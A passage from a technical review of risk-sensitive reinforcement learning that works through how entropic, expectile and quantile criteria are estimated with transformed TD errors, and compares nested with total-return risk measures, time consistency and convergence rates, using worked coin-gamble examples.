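If the agent draws one payoff x and puts it into the formula for the entropic value, the logarithm undoes the exponential, (1/β) log exp(βx) = x. The estimates therefore average to E[X], which is 5 for the coin gamble, whatever β is. If the agent instead draws two payoffs and averages their exponentials before taking the logarithm, it gets 10, 3.80 or 0 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, which average to 4.40. Larger samples bring the average closer to 3.80, but any finite sample leaves some bias.

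No function of a single payoff gives an unbiased estimate of the entropic value for every gamble. If a gamble pays either 10 or 0, the average of any such function is linear in the probability of winning, but the entropic value is not, so the two cannot agree at every probability. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) attribute the field's long focus on problems in which the agent already knows the transition probabilities to this bias.

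Thoppe and colleagues warn against a less obvious form of the same mistake, a multiplicative update that looks natural for exponentiated values and replaces the estimate Z with Z^(1−α)·exp(βX)^α. Under this update, log(Z)/β is an ordinary running average of X, so the agent learns the mean again.

Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues describe another case in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025), an actor-critic method by Enders and colleagues. Its training target uses one sampled next state but computes the exponential average over the next actions exactly. An agent that fits this target by least squares is averse to randomness in its own actions but neutral towards randomness in its environment. Enders and colleagues accepted this bias because they wanted a good policy and did not need exact values.

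### Transforming the TD error exponentially

To learn the entropic value, an agent does not need an unbiased estimate of it. It needs an update whose average is zero when the estimate is right. Let

f(δ) = (exp(βδ) − 1)/β.

At the fixed point m, the average of f(X − m) is zero, so

E[exp(β(X − m))] = 1.

Since m is a constant, the factor exp(−βm) comes out of the average:

exp(−βm) E[exp(βX)] = 1, and therefore m = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)].

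This is exactly the entropic value. The derivation's only assumption about the distribution is that E[exp(βX)] is finite. The agent uses one TD error per update.

For the coin at β = −0.1, when the estimate is 3.80, a win produces an error of +6.20 and a loss produces an error of −3.80. The function f turns these into +4.62 and −4.62, which cancel. For errors much smaller than 1/|β|, f(δ) is approximately δ + ½βδ².

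Shen and colleagues (2014) include this case as the shortfall with u(x) = exp(βx) and acceptance level 1. But this u decreases when β is negative, which violates their requirement that u be increasing. Dividing u by β, as in f above, makes it increasing.

Udovichenko and colleagues reach the same rule from a loss function. The Itakura-Saito distance between two positive numbers x and y is x/y − log(x/y) − 1. It belongs to a family of losses, the Bregman divergences, for which the best single prediction of a random quantity is its mean. They use the distance to compare exp(β·target) with exp(βV). The mean of exp(β·target) is what the agent needs, and the ratio of the two exponentials is just exp(βδ). The loss is therefore proportional to

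exp(βδ) − βδ − 1,

and a gradient step on it changes V in proportion to f(δ). They prove that, under mild conditions, the minimiser of this loss satisfies the entropic version of the Bellman equation, the equation that relates the value of each state to the values of its successors. The loss itself comes from an earlier paper on hedging.

The drawback of the rule is its slope, exp(βδ). When β is negative, the slope grows without limit as the error becomes more negative and shrinks toward zero as it becomes more positive. Suppose the agent has β = −0.1, a step size of 0.1 and an estimate of 5, and receives a payoff of −95. The error of −100 lowers the estimate by about 22,000. Because f never exceeds 1/|β| = 10, no later update can raise the estimate by more than 1, so the agent would need more than 22,000 updates to recover from a single bad outcome. For a risk-seeking agent, one very good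 outcome can instead send the estimate far too high.

The convergence result of Shen and colleagues requires the slope of f to stay between two positive bounds, which the exponential's slope does not. Their remedy is to replace f by straight lines outside a certain range of TD errors. If no reward exceeds R in size, every TD error at the solution lies within 2R/(1 − γ) of zero, so replacing f outside that range does not move the fixed point. With the coin's payoffs and no later states, errors stay within ±10 and the slope varies between 0.37 and 2.7. But with rewards of up to 10 in size at every step and γ = 0.9, the range is ±200, and the slope runs from about 2·10⁻⁹ to 5·10⁸. The agent still converges in theory, but the bounds are so far apart that the guarantee has little practical value.

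### Learning the exponentiated value

The agent can also learn Z(s) = exp(βV(s)) and take the logarithm only when it needs V. Without discounting, the exponential of a sum of rewards is a product of exponentials, so under a fixed policy

Z(s) = E[exp(βr) Z(s′)],

with Z = 1 at the end of an episode. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use this equation to sharpen bounds on how fast an agent can learn. Rewards multiply the next state's value, where in the ordinary Bellman equation they are added to it. The right-hand side is linear in Z and has no logarithm outside the average, so a single transition gives an unbiased estimate of it.

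In the earlier example with rewards spread over several steps, each reward of 1 multiplies Z by e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 when β = −0.1. The state that gives ten such rewards has Z = 0.368, and the state that gives none has Z = 1. The gamble between them has Z = 0.684, or V = 3.80 as before. The sure option gives four rewards and has Z = 0.670, or V = 4. Because a lower Z means a higher value when β is negative, the agent has to pick the action with the smallest Z, which is the sure option here.

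In a table of values, this method is closely related to transforming the TD error. Suppose the agent updates Z by

Z ← Z + α[exp(βX) − Z].

Rewriting this in terms of V = (1/β) log Z gives

V ← V + (1/β) log(1 + α[exp(βδ) − 1]).

If α[exp(βδ) − 1] is small, the change in V is approximately αf(δ), because log(1 + x) ≈ x for small x. The two methods therefore agree in the limit of small steps but differ when an error is large. The new Z is a weighted average of the old Z and exp(βX), so the new V always lies between the old V and the target X. After the payoff of −95, the estimate falls by about 77 instead of 22,000.

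Fei and colleagues built a Q-learning algorithm on this update in an earlier paper, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Near-Optimal Risk-Sample Tradeoff in Regret* (2020). Their agent stores Q-values, exponentiates them, averages in the new target and takes the logarithm. To encourage exploration, it raises its value estimates for rarely tried actions. When β is negative, it subtracts a bonus from the exponentiated value, because a smaller Z means a larger Q.

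Thoppe and colleagues propose a variant that keeps two running estimates. The first tracks the average of the exponentiated targets using larger steps. The second, Q, moves in smaller steps towards the rescaled logarithm of that average. Because the first estimate adapts faster, it is close to the true average when the agent takes its logarithm, so little bias remains.

Noorani and colleagues apply the idea to an actor-critic method with neural networks. The critic learns Z by minimising the squared difference between Z(s) and the exponentiated target, and the actor adjusts the policy using that difference. Udovichenko and colleagues object that this squared loss depends on the absolute level of the values. At β = −0.1, adding 100 to every payoff leaves the agent's preferences unchanged but multiplies the loss by e^(−20), or about two billionths. The Itakura-Saito loss avoids this problem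 because it depends only on δ.

### Discounting and tasks without an end

With a discount factor below 1, the equation becomes

Z(s) = E[exp(βr) Z(s′)^γ],

which is no longer linear in Z. One transition still gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side, but the solution is in general not the exponential utility of the discounted return. Suppose the agent tosses the coin one step from now, with γ = 0.5 and β = −0.1. The discounted payoff is 5 or 0, which has an entropic value of 2.19. The equation instead takes the coin's value at the next step, 3.80, and halves it to 1.90.

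Noorani and colleagues treat the equation as an approximation that becomes exact at γ = 1. Thoppe and colleagues state that its solution equals the expected exponential utility of the discounted return. This is true if nothing random happens after the next state and action, but the coin example shows that it isn't true in general. Their algorithms converge to the equation's solution, so an agent using them learns 1.90.

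Some tasks have neither discounting nor an end, such as running a queue indefinitely. Z then usually grows or shrinks without limit, so the agent has to divide out Z's long-run growth rate. Borkar published a Q-learning algorithm for this case in 2002. According to Sassone and Pang (2026), in *Two-timescale variational Q-learning for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains*, the algorithm converges but can make large errors along the way. Each update multiplies by the exponential of a cost and divides by the current estimate for a reference state and action, and both operations can magnify errors.

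Sassone and Pang avoid both operations by learning the adversary's probabilities explicitly. Their agent updates its estimate of those probabilities quickly and its estimate of the logarithmic value slowly. It adds costs without exponentiating them. But the agent has to estimate the true transition probabilities from data, so the method is not fully model-free.

### Weighting errors by a sigmoid

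Delétang and colleagues proposed a third kind of rule because, they wrote, no model-free method exists for estimating the free energy under general unknown distributions. They inferred this from the bias of single-sample estimates, but the exponential transformation of the TD error, which Shen and colleagues had published seven years earlier, is such a method. The stronger argument for the third rule is that large errors produce less extreme updates.

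Their update is

V ← V + 2α S(δ) δ, where S(δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−βδ)).

S is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. At β = 0 it equals ½ everywhere, and the rule reduces to standard TD learning. When β is negative, the factor 2S(δ) approaches 2 for large negative errors and 0 for large positive ones, so a negative error never moves the estimate by more than twice the standard update. In the earlier example, where the error is −100, the estimate falls by about 20.

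For Gaussian targets the fixed point is exactly the entropic value. To show this, Delétang and colleagues pair each positive error δ with the negative error of the same size. Let the target have mean μ and variance σ², and let the current estimate be v. The ratio of the probability density at v + δ to the density at v − δ is

exp(−2δ(v − μ)/σ²),

and the ratio of the weights the rule gives to these two errors is S(δ)/S(−δ) = exp(βδ). Multiplying them gives the ratio of the upward push to the downward push:

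exp(δ[β − 2(v − μ)/σ²]).

The bracket is zero when v = μ + βσ²/2, the entropic value of a Gaussian, and every pair of errors then cancels. If v is lower, the upward push is stronger in every pair, and if v is higher, the downward push is stronger. The average update therefore moves the estimate towards the entropic value.

The argument needs the ratio of the two densities to be exponential in δ, with the same rate for every pair. A few other distributions satisfy this at one particular β. A coin that pays 10 with probability 62.2% and otherwise 0, for example, has an entropic value of 5 at β = −0.1, and the sigmoid rule also gives 5. In general, though, the pairs do not cancel and the fixed point is biased. For the fair coin, the rule settles where

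(10 − v)/(1 + exp(0.1(10 − v))) = v/(1 + exp(−0.1v)),

which gives v ≈ 3.70 instead of 3.80. The difference is small because for small errors the sigmoid rule also transforms δ into approximately δ + ½βδ². Both rules therefore give the mean plus (β/2) times the variance when β is small.

With larger stakes or a stronger aversion to risk, the bias can be severe.

| Gamble | β | Mean | Mean + (β/2)·variance | Entropic value | Sigmoid rule |
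|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 0, equal chance | −0.1 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.70 |
| 10 or 0, equal chance | −1 | 5 | −7.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 100 with probability 99%, otherwise 0 | −0.1 | 99 | 94.05 | 46.0 | 0.9 or 97.8 |

The last gamble has two possible values under the sigmoid rule because the transformed error does not always increase with δ. At β = −0.1, it peaks at about 5.6 when δ is 13, then falls back towards zero. The earlier proof of a unique fixed point assumed an increasing f, so it does not apply. If the agent's estimate starts at 0, each win gives an error of 100, which the rule shrinks to less than 0.01. The occasional losses hold the estimate near 0.9, even though the gamble pays 100 in 99 cases out of 100. If the estimate starts above about 57, the average update takes it to 97.8. Udovichenko and colleagues point out that the loss function implied by the sigmoid rule is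 not convex, so it can have more than one minimum.

Delétang and colleagues noticed that an unlucky starting estimate can make S(δ) almost zero for most of the data, which they describe as slowing learning. In the last gamble, however, more updates would not help, because 0.9 is a stable fixed point. They suggest replacing S with η + (1 − 2η)S, which keeps the weight from falling below a small number η. With η = 0.05, the fixed point near 0.9 disappears. They found that the adjustment worked well when β was near zero, especially when they used it only for the first few updates.

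## Theory: risk at each step compared with risk in the total return

The target of a TD update contains the value of the next state. An agent that transforms its errors has already adjusted that value for all the risk that comes later, and it then adjusts the whole target again for the risk of the current step. What it learns is a nested valuation,

ρ(r₀ + γρ(r₁ + γρ(r₂ + …))),

where ρ is the valuation that f produces for a single gamble. The policy that maximises this quantity need not be the best one for somebody who applies ρ once, to the total return.

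Suppose that an agent with κ = 0.5 tosses two fair coins in turn, each for 10 or 0, without discounting. After the first toss, the second is worth 2.5 to the agent. The target for the first toss is therefore 12.5 or 2.5, which the agent values at 5. The total, however, is 20, 10 or 0 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and its expectile m with the same weights satisfies

½[¼(20 − m) + ½(10 − m)] = 1.5·¼m, which gives m ≈ 6.67.

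The mean is 10. The nested value is lower than 6.67 because it doesn't account for the chance that a win on one coin makes up for a loss on the other.

The agent's valuation also depends on when it learns the outcomes. If somebody tosses both coins out of sight and announces only the total, there is just one random step, and the same agent values the bet at 6.67. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) gives an example with travel times. With probability 90%, traffic is normal and the trip takes 10 minutes. Otherwise it takes between 20 and 80 minutes, with all times equally likely. The worst half of all trips averages 18 minutes. Now suppose the traveller will learn about the traffic before leaving, and averages over the worst half at both stages. The busy case then counts as 65 minutes, and the overall value is 21 minutes.

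### Why the entropic measure is an exception

For the entropic measure at β = −0.1, one coin is worth 3.80, so the nested value of two coins is 7.60. Applying the measure to the total X gives the same value, since the average of exp(βX) is ¼e⁻² + ½e⁻¹ + ¼ ≈ 0.468 and −10 log 0.468 ≈ 7.60.

This is true of any undiscounted task. The nested value satisfies V(s) = (1/β) log E[exp(β(r + V(s′)))]. Substituting Z = exp(βV) gives Z(s) = E[exp(βr) Z(s′)], which the exponential utility of the total return also satisfies. According to *Dynamic risk measures* (2010), under a mild technical condition, the entropic measure with a constant β is the only convex risk measure that depends only on the distribution of the outcome and is consistent over time. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, remark that nested and total-return criteria are equivalent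 whenever there is no discounting, but Osogami's travel times are a counterexample for CVaR, which their survey also covers.

Discounting breaks the agreement because the entropic measure does not scale with the stakes. Write m_β(X) for the entropic value of X. Then

γ m_β(X) = m_{β/γ}(γX).

The left-hand side is the value a nested agent assigns to a gamble one step away. The right-hand side is the value of the discounted gamble under a more extreme risk parameter, β/γ. An agent concerned with the total return uses β itself for the discounted gamble. This agent's effective risk parameter at the time of the gamble is only γβ, or γ²β if the gamble is two steps away, so it is nearly risk-neutral about the distant future.

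*RASR* lists three properties that a designer might want from a risk measure: the value depends only on the total return, it is consistent over time, and it scales in proportion to the rewards. Among convex risk measures, only the mean and the worst case have all three. A risk-averse expectile applied at each step scales with the rewards, but its value does not depend only on the total return. The entropic measure has that property only when γ = 1.

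### Plans that the agent later abandons

A plan is time-consistent if the agent still wants to follow it when it solves the problem again later. Suppose that the choice between the coin and the sure 4 comes one step from now, with γ = 0.5 and β = −0.1. An agent that evaluates the discounted total values the coin at 2.19 today and the sure payment at 2, so it plans to gamble. One step later, it values the coin at 3.80 and the sure payment at 4, so it takes the payment, even though it has learned nothing new. The nested agent compares 1.90 with 2 today and 3.80 with 4 one step later, so it chooses the sure payment both times.

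Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz recount a 1976 example by Jaquette in which an agent chooses between two options every second step. The bold option pays 8 or 0 one step later with equal probability. The cautious option pays 1 immediately and has a 10% chance of paying 8 one step later. With γ = ½ and β = −1, the nested optimum is to be cautious every time, while the best plan for the total return is to be cautious once and bold from then on. But an agent that solves the problem again at each choice finds the same plan each time, so it always takes the cautious option.

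Such reversals can also happen without discounting. Suppose an agent with κ = 0.5 judges five rounds of the coin by the expectile of their total. Gambling in every round is worth 20.31 and taking the sure 4 in every round is worth 20, so it prefers the first plan to the second. After one toss, whether it won or lost, four more gambles are worth 15.38 and four sure payments are worth 16, so it stops gambling. It therefore ends up with one gamble followed by four sure payments, a plan it valued at only 18.5 at the outset. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes this pattern, in which an agent prefers one prospect today but will prefer the other tomorrow in every possible state. It also notes that applying a risk measure to the remaining total is the prevalent approach among practitioners.

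Ruling out such reversals requires nesting. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, restate a theorem for risk measures that are monotone, translation-invariant and zero for a payoff of zero. If such a measure never reverses a preference in this way, it must consist of one-step measures, each applied to the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. If those one-step measures also depend only on the current state, an optimal policy needs no memory of the past, and the agent can find it by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end. In a discounted task that never ends, the optimal policy is also stationary, meaning it uses the same rule at every step. The agent can therefore store one value for each state and action, which makes Q-learning with transformed errors possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning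 for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* uses nested expectiles for similar reasons, since a trader has to be willing to carry out the later trades of a hedging plan.

### The case for the final total

The nested value can be hard to make sense of for someone who cares about the total. With a hundred coins and κ = 0.5, it is 250, while the expectile of the total is about 478 because wins and losses largely even out. The chance that a hundred tosses bring in 250 or less is under one in three million, so the nested agent is treating a hundred mild risks as one severe risk. It would take the sure 4 a hundred times, giving up 100 in expected reward to avoid a risk that almost disappears in the total.

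*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) calls nested measures "short-sighted" because they define risk step by step, and argues that people care more about the risk of the whole process. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) credits nested measures with consistency and convenient recursions but finds them typically hard to interpret. For example, a tail average of tail averages is much harder to explain to a client than a 5% chance of losing more than a given sum.

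Time consistency also does not by itself determine which policy a designer should choose. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, one can construct nested risk measures that make a given policy time-consistent. Consistency also matters less for an agent that commits to its first plan, since it never reverses that plan. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) uses such a "precommitment" agent as its benchmark. Commitment is reasonable for a program that runs one policy to the end of an episode, but less so for a fund whose managers review their strategy every quarter.

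### Adding the past to the state

An agent that optimises the total return needs to know its total so far. In the five-round example, an agent testing whether it can reach an expectile of 20 maximises the average of f(total − 20), where f is the two-slope function. With one round left, it should take the sure 4 if it has between 13 and 19, and gamble otherwise. With 16, for example, the sure payment brings it exactly to 20. With 25 it cannot fall below 20, and with 5 it cannot reach 20, so in both cases only the mean matters.

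The remedy is to add the accumulated reward to the state. The agent solves the enlarged problem for a trial value and raises that value until the best achievable average of f falls to zero. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a similar two-level search for a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. With discounting, their state also contains the current discount factor, since a reward adds less to the total the later it comes. For the entropic measure, adding only the discount factor is enough, because past rewards do not affect which action is best.

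Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, add a risk level instead. Their agent maximises a quantile of the return, also called value-at-risk: the largest amount that it reaches with probability at least 1 − α. It learns a value Q(s, α, a) for every risk level α on a grid. After each reward, it works out how much it still needs,

(Q(s, α, a) − r)/γ,

and moves to the lowest risk level at which the next state offers that amount.

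In a two-round example without discounting, an agent chooses between the coin and a sure 4 in each round, with α = 25%. Taking the sure payment twice guarantees 8, but gambling first can give the agent a 75% chance of at least 10. If it wins the first toss, it already has 10, so its risk level drops to 0 and it takes the sure 4. If it loses, it still needs 10, so its risk level rises to 50% and it gambles again. The best choice in the second round therefore depends on the first toss. A nested 25% quantile instead values each coin at 0, because the chance of losing is 50%, so the agent takes the sure 4 twice. Gambling first raises the 25% quantile of the total from 8 to 10, but it also brings a 25% chance of ending with nothing, which the quantile does not reflect.

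The update is another transformation of TD errors. To learn a quantile, the agent moves its estimate up in proportion to α after a positive error and down in proportion to 1 − α after a negative one, regardless of the error's size. Because this f is flat on either side of zero, it can leave the fixed point undetermined, as the sign-only rule can. Hau and colleagues therefore make f steep but continuous near zero and give it a slight slope elsewhere, which makes the fixed point unique. For each observed transition, the agent averages the update over all the risk levels of the next state. Together, the values at those levels describe the whole distribution of later returns, so the agent no longer reduces the future to a single risk-adjusted number.

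The comparison of policies used seven small tasks with γ = 0.9 and 100 steps, and each policy ran for 10,000 episodes. The table gives the 25% quantile of the discounted return, where higher is better.

| Task | Risk-neutral | Nested quantile | Quantile of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walk | −9.72 | −86.10 | −9.11 |
| Inventory, first version | 234.60 | 202.49 | 237.05 |
| Inventory, second version | 957.45 | 953.00 | 968.31 |
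| Machine replacement | −2.95 | −20.00 | −2.84 |
| Population control | −15,077.83 | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 |
| River swim | 32.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Gambler's ruin | 3.14 | 0.00 | 4.78 |

The last column shows policies that Hau and colleagues computed from known transition probabilities with 4,096 risk levels. Their model-free Q-learning, with 256 levels, performed similarly. As expected, the method does best on the quantity it optimises. More informatively, the nested policy did worse than the risk-neutral one on five of the seven tasks. This may be partly because a nested 25% quantile ignores any danger with less than a 25% chance at a single step, even if many steps in a row make it almost certain. The two-slope rule does not ignore such dangers, so we can't infer much from these results about how nested expectiles would have done.

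### Porteus's formulation of discounted exponential utility

Because its risk parameter shrinks with every step of delay, an agent that optimises the exponential utility of the discounted return would need a different set of values for every delay. Porteus (1975), in *On the Optimality of Structured Policies in Countable Stage Decision Processes*, gave conditions under which a discounted problem with constant risk aversion has an optimal stationary policy. His formulation keeps β fixed:

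Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (γ/β) log E[exp(β maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′))].

This is a nested entropic criterion. In terms of exponentiated values, it is the equation Z = E[exp(βr)Z^γ] from the discussion of discounting above, with β/γ in place of β. Each application of the right-hand side multiplies the distance between any two sets of values by at most γ, so the equation has exactly one solution.

Economists have used the same recursion to study saving. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz cite Bommier and Le Grand's result that, under this recursion, more risk-averse households always save more as a precaution, which is not true of some other recursive preferences. In machine learning, the recursion had no model-free algorithm with a proof of convergence until Thoppe and colleagues provided one in 2026. They chose the recursion over the direct criterion because time-varying policies are harder to compute and learn, and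 a fixed β allows a single table of values that the agent can update from sampled transitions.

An agent that accounts for risk at each step optimises a substitute for the criterion based on the total return. Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, state that the two criteria can rank stationary policies differently. For risk-averse agents in tasks that have non-negative rewards and end under every stationary policy, they bound the difference between the best exponentiated values under the two criteria by K(1 − γ), where K is an upper limit on the expected number of steps. Those values lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the bound is somewhat useful for K = 20, where it equals 0.2, but guarantees nothing for K = 100, where it equals 1.

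## Theory: when learning converges, and how fast

The fixed-point equation gives the values at which an agent's estimates can settle, but it does not show that they will reach those values, because in a task with several steps the targets contain other estimates that also change as the agent learns. Shen and colleagues proved that Q-learning with transformed errors converges, with probability 1, to the nested values that solve the equation. Their theorem covers tasks with finitely many states, actions and reward values, in which the agent stores a separate estimate for each state-action pair in a table. The theorem has three further conditions.

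- The function f is strictly increasing, and its slope between any two points lies between a positive number ε and a finite number L.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

The condition on step sizes is standard in reinforcement learning. It requires their sum to be infinite, because otherwise the estimate might stop moving before it reached the solution. It also requires the sum of their squares to be finite, because otherwise the noise in the samples might never average out. A step size of 1/N at the Nth update meets both requirements.

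The agent that drew three zeros from the coin gamble and never gambled again violates the second condition. A softmax rule with a fixed temperature avoids this. Shen and colleagues show that the estimates stay bounded, so every action keeps at least some minimum probability. The agent therefore keeps returning to every state forever, as long as it can reach each state from every other.

### How much each update shrinks the error

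The core of the proof is an argument about averaged updates. Suppose that the agent updates its whole table at once, using the average correction instead of a single sample. The new table is

(HQ)(s, a) = Q(s, a) + αE[f(r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))].

The solution Q\* satisfies HQ\* = Q\*, because its average correction is zero. Let D be the largest gap between Q and Q\* over all states and actions, and write V(s′) and V\*(s′) for the best values in state s′ under the two tables. For any given transition, the TD errors under Q and Q\* differ by

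γ[V(s′) − V\*(s′)] − [Q(s, a) − Q\*(s, a)].

Applying f multiplies this difference by some slope ξ between ε and L, which can vary from one transition to another. Collecting the terms gives

(HQ − HQ\*)(s, a) = (1 − αE[ξ])[Q(s, a) − Q\*(s, a)] + αγE[ξ(V(s′) − V\*(s′))].

Neither Q − Q\* nor V − V\* exceeds D in size, since the best values in two tables cannot differ by more than the tables do. If α is at most 1/L, the coefficient 1 − αE[ξ] is not negative, so the size of the right-hand side is at most

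(1 − αE[ξ])D + αγE[ξ]D = (1 − α(1 − γ)E[ξ])D ≤ (1 − αε(1 − γ))D.

One averaged update therefore multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − αε(1 − γ). The averaged update is thus a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same solution from any starting point. Real updates use single samples, but the upper bound L stops the noise in f(δ) from growing faster than the estimates, so a standard theorem on noisy iterations extends the result to them.

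For the two-slope rule, ε = 1 − |κ| and L = 1 + |κ|. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the factor is 0.95 at κ = 0 and 0.995 at κ = 0.9, so under this bound, learning is about ten times slower at κ = 0.9.

Learning really is this slow on some tasks. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 at every step, forever. Its value is 10 for any κ, because nothing is random. If the agent's estimate starts at 0, every error is positive, and the agent multiplies each one by 1 − κ.

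| κ | Factor per update at α = 0.5 | Updates to remove 99% of the error | Estimate after a million updates with α = 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 90 | 7.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 182 | 5.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 919 | 1.34 |

The last column shows that learning can be very slow even when it is guaranteed to converge. Step sizes of 1/N and 1/N^0.6 both satisfy the theorem's conditions, but after a million updates, the most cautious agent's estimate of the state's value, which should be 10, is 1.34 with 1/N and 9.98 with 1/N^0.6.

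For the coin gamble, the averaged update approaches the gamble's value equally fast at every κ, because the agent multiplies half of its errors by 1 − κ and the other half by 1 + κ, and these factors average 1. A strongly risk-averse agent is slow to learn that something is better than it first estimated. In the task with a sure 1 at every step, an agent with κ = 0.9 that starts with an estimate of 20 instead of 0 removes 99% of its error in 47 updates. High starting estimates can therefore help a strongly risk-averse agent learn much faster.

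### Functions that break the conditions

An exponential function meets the slope condition only after the truncation described earlier. The truncation makes f linear for errors too large to occur at the solution, so it doesn't change the fixed point. In the earlier example, with β = −0.1, γ = 0.9 and rewards of up to 10 in size, the contraction argument allows a step size of at most about 2·10⁻⁹. Under the bound, halving the error could take more than 10¹⁸ updates.

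Power functions also fail near zero. If the agent squares its errors and keeps their sign, the slope at zero is 0, so its corrections shrink faster than its errors. When it learns the value of a sure 4 from a starting estimate of 0 with α = 0.1, it removes 99% of the error in about 240 updates, but needs about 24,700 more to remove 99% of the remainder. If the agent instead takes the square root of each error's size and keeps the sign, the slope at zero is infinite, so it overshoots. With the same α, its estimate ends up jumping between 0.0025 above and 0.0025 below the sure payment.

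Shen and colleagues suggest, as a heuristic, replacing a power function with a straight line for errors smaller than some φ, and they did so in their own experiment. Small errors occur at the solution, so this change can move the fixed point slightly, unlike the change for large errors. A small φ also gives poor bounds. For squared errors, φ = 0.01 makes the slope near zero 0.01, so ε can be at most 0.01.

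The theorem doesn't cover Delétang and colleagues' sigmoid rule, because its transformed error falls again when δ is large. It also doesn't cover functions that clip large errors, because they become flat, so robust TD learning needs separate proofs for them.

### Linear features

When a task has too many states for a table, the agent can describe each state by a list of numbers, called features, and estimate the state's value as a weighted sum of them. Changing one weight changes the estimated value of every state that shares the feature. After each update, the agent has to fit the new values as closely as the features allow. This fitting can increase the largest error, so the contraction argument for tables fails.

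For expected values under a fixed policy, the standard proof avoids this problem by measuring the error as an average of squares, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. Neither the fitting nor the averaging over next states can increase this error. A risk-averse agent, however, averages over next states as if an adversary had altered their probabilities, and the altered probabilities may put a lot of weight on states that the policy rarely visits.

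Köse and Ruszczyński (2020), in *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods*, work out how much altering the adversary can do before the proof fails. Let d be the largest proportion by which it can change any transition probability. Averaging over next states can then increase the error by a factor of up to √(1 + d), so they require

γ√(1 + d) < 1.

Their multistep version, in which each error also corrects the values of states visited earlier, requires γ(1 + d) < 1.

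This allows only mild risk aversion. For an expectile, the adversary can multiply the probability of a rare outcome by nearly (1 + κ)/(1 − κ). The condition for the one-step method then holds only up to κ ≈ 0.105 with γ = 0.9, and only up to κ ≈ 0.01 with γ = 0.99. Both limits are below the κ of 0.2 that an agent must exceed to prefer a sure 4 to the coin gamble.

The method also differs from transforming a single TD error because it needs an unbiased estimate of the next step's risk. Köse and Ruszczyński get one by drawing several next states from the same state and computing the risk of that small sample. They treat the average of such estimates as their target risk measure. Drawing several next states is easy in a simulator, but an agent in the real world usually sees only one.

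Their experiment simulated vehicles at 50 locations, with four next states drawn at a time and γ = 0.95. The risk measure penalised the average amount by which outcomes were worse than the mean. With four samples, this measure can raise the weight on a rare bad outcome by about 75%, which makes γ√(1 + d) about 1.26. This is outside the theorem's conditions, but the agent still learned well and even earned a higher average profit than the risk-neutral version. The condition is sufficient for convergence, and this result suggests it is stricter than necessary.

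Guin, Borkar and Bhatnagar (2025), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation*, let the policy change as well. Their agent minimises the long-run growth rate of an exponentiated cost, without discounting, using three coupled updates that run at different speeds. The critic is the fastest and learns exponentiated values with linear features, while the actor is the slowest. The middle update estimates the direction in which the actor should move. This update is needed because the formula for that direction averages over the adversary's probabilities, while the agent's data come from the real ones. The agent corrects for the mismatch by reweighting its samples. Ordinary TD learning with features can diverge on reweighted data, so the middle update uses a variant designed to remain stable.

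The policy provably converges, with probability 1, to the set of points where the estimated direction is zero. Such a point may not be the best policy, or even a point where the true direction is zero, because the features introduce error. The proof gives no rate of convergence. It also requires the features to be non-negative and orthogonal, so each state can have only one non-zero feature. In practice, this means sorting the states into groups and learning one number per group.

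### Rates for exponential utility

Three papers from 2026 give rates for exponential criteria. The first two concern the discounted, nested criterion that Porteus formulated.

Thoppe and colleagues proved that both of their algorithms converge with probability 1. One keeps two running estimates, and its proof is fairly conventional because the logarithmic values obey a contraction like the one above. The other learns the exponentiated values Z directly, and its proof needs a different argument. Suppose every entry of the table lies between m and M times its correct value Z\*, where m < 1 < M. Z enters its own equation raised to the power γ, so the average targets lie between m^γ and M^γ times Z\*, and these two factors are closer to 1 than m and M are. With γ = 0.5, for example, if entries are at most four times their correct values, their average targets are at most twice the correct values.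 The averaged updates therefore squeeze the ratios of the entries to their correct values towards 1.

They also proved a convergence rate for the algorithm with two estimates. If the larger step size is n^(−b), with b between ½ and 1, and the smaller one shrinks more quickly, the expected error after n updates is at most a constant times n^(−b/2). With b close to 1, this is nearly 1/√n, so halving this bound takes about four times as much data. The result assumes that a simulator draws each state-action pair independently and that every pair has a positive probability.

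The constant in the bound matters as much as the rate because it contains a factor exp(3|β|R/(γ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest absolute reward. At β = −0.1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is about 28 when R = 1 and about 3·10¹⁴ when R = 10. Since the error bound falls only as 1/√n, the amount of data needed to guarantee a given error grows with the square of this factor.

Naskar and colleagues removed the need for a simulator. Their agent learns from one continuous stream of experience under a fixed behaviour policy. The policy has to visit every state and action, and the influence of the starting point has to decay exponentially. Both algorithms then reach an error of about 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors.

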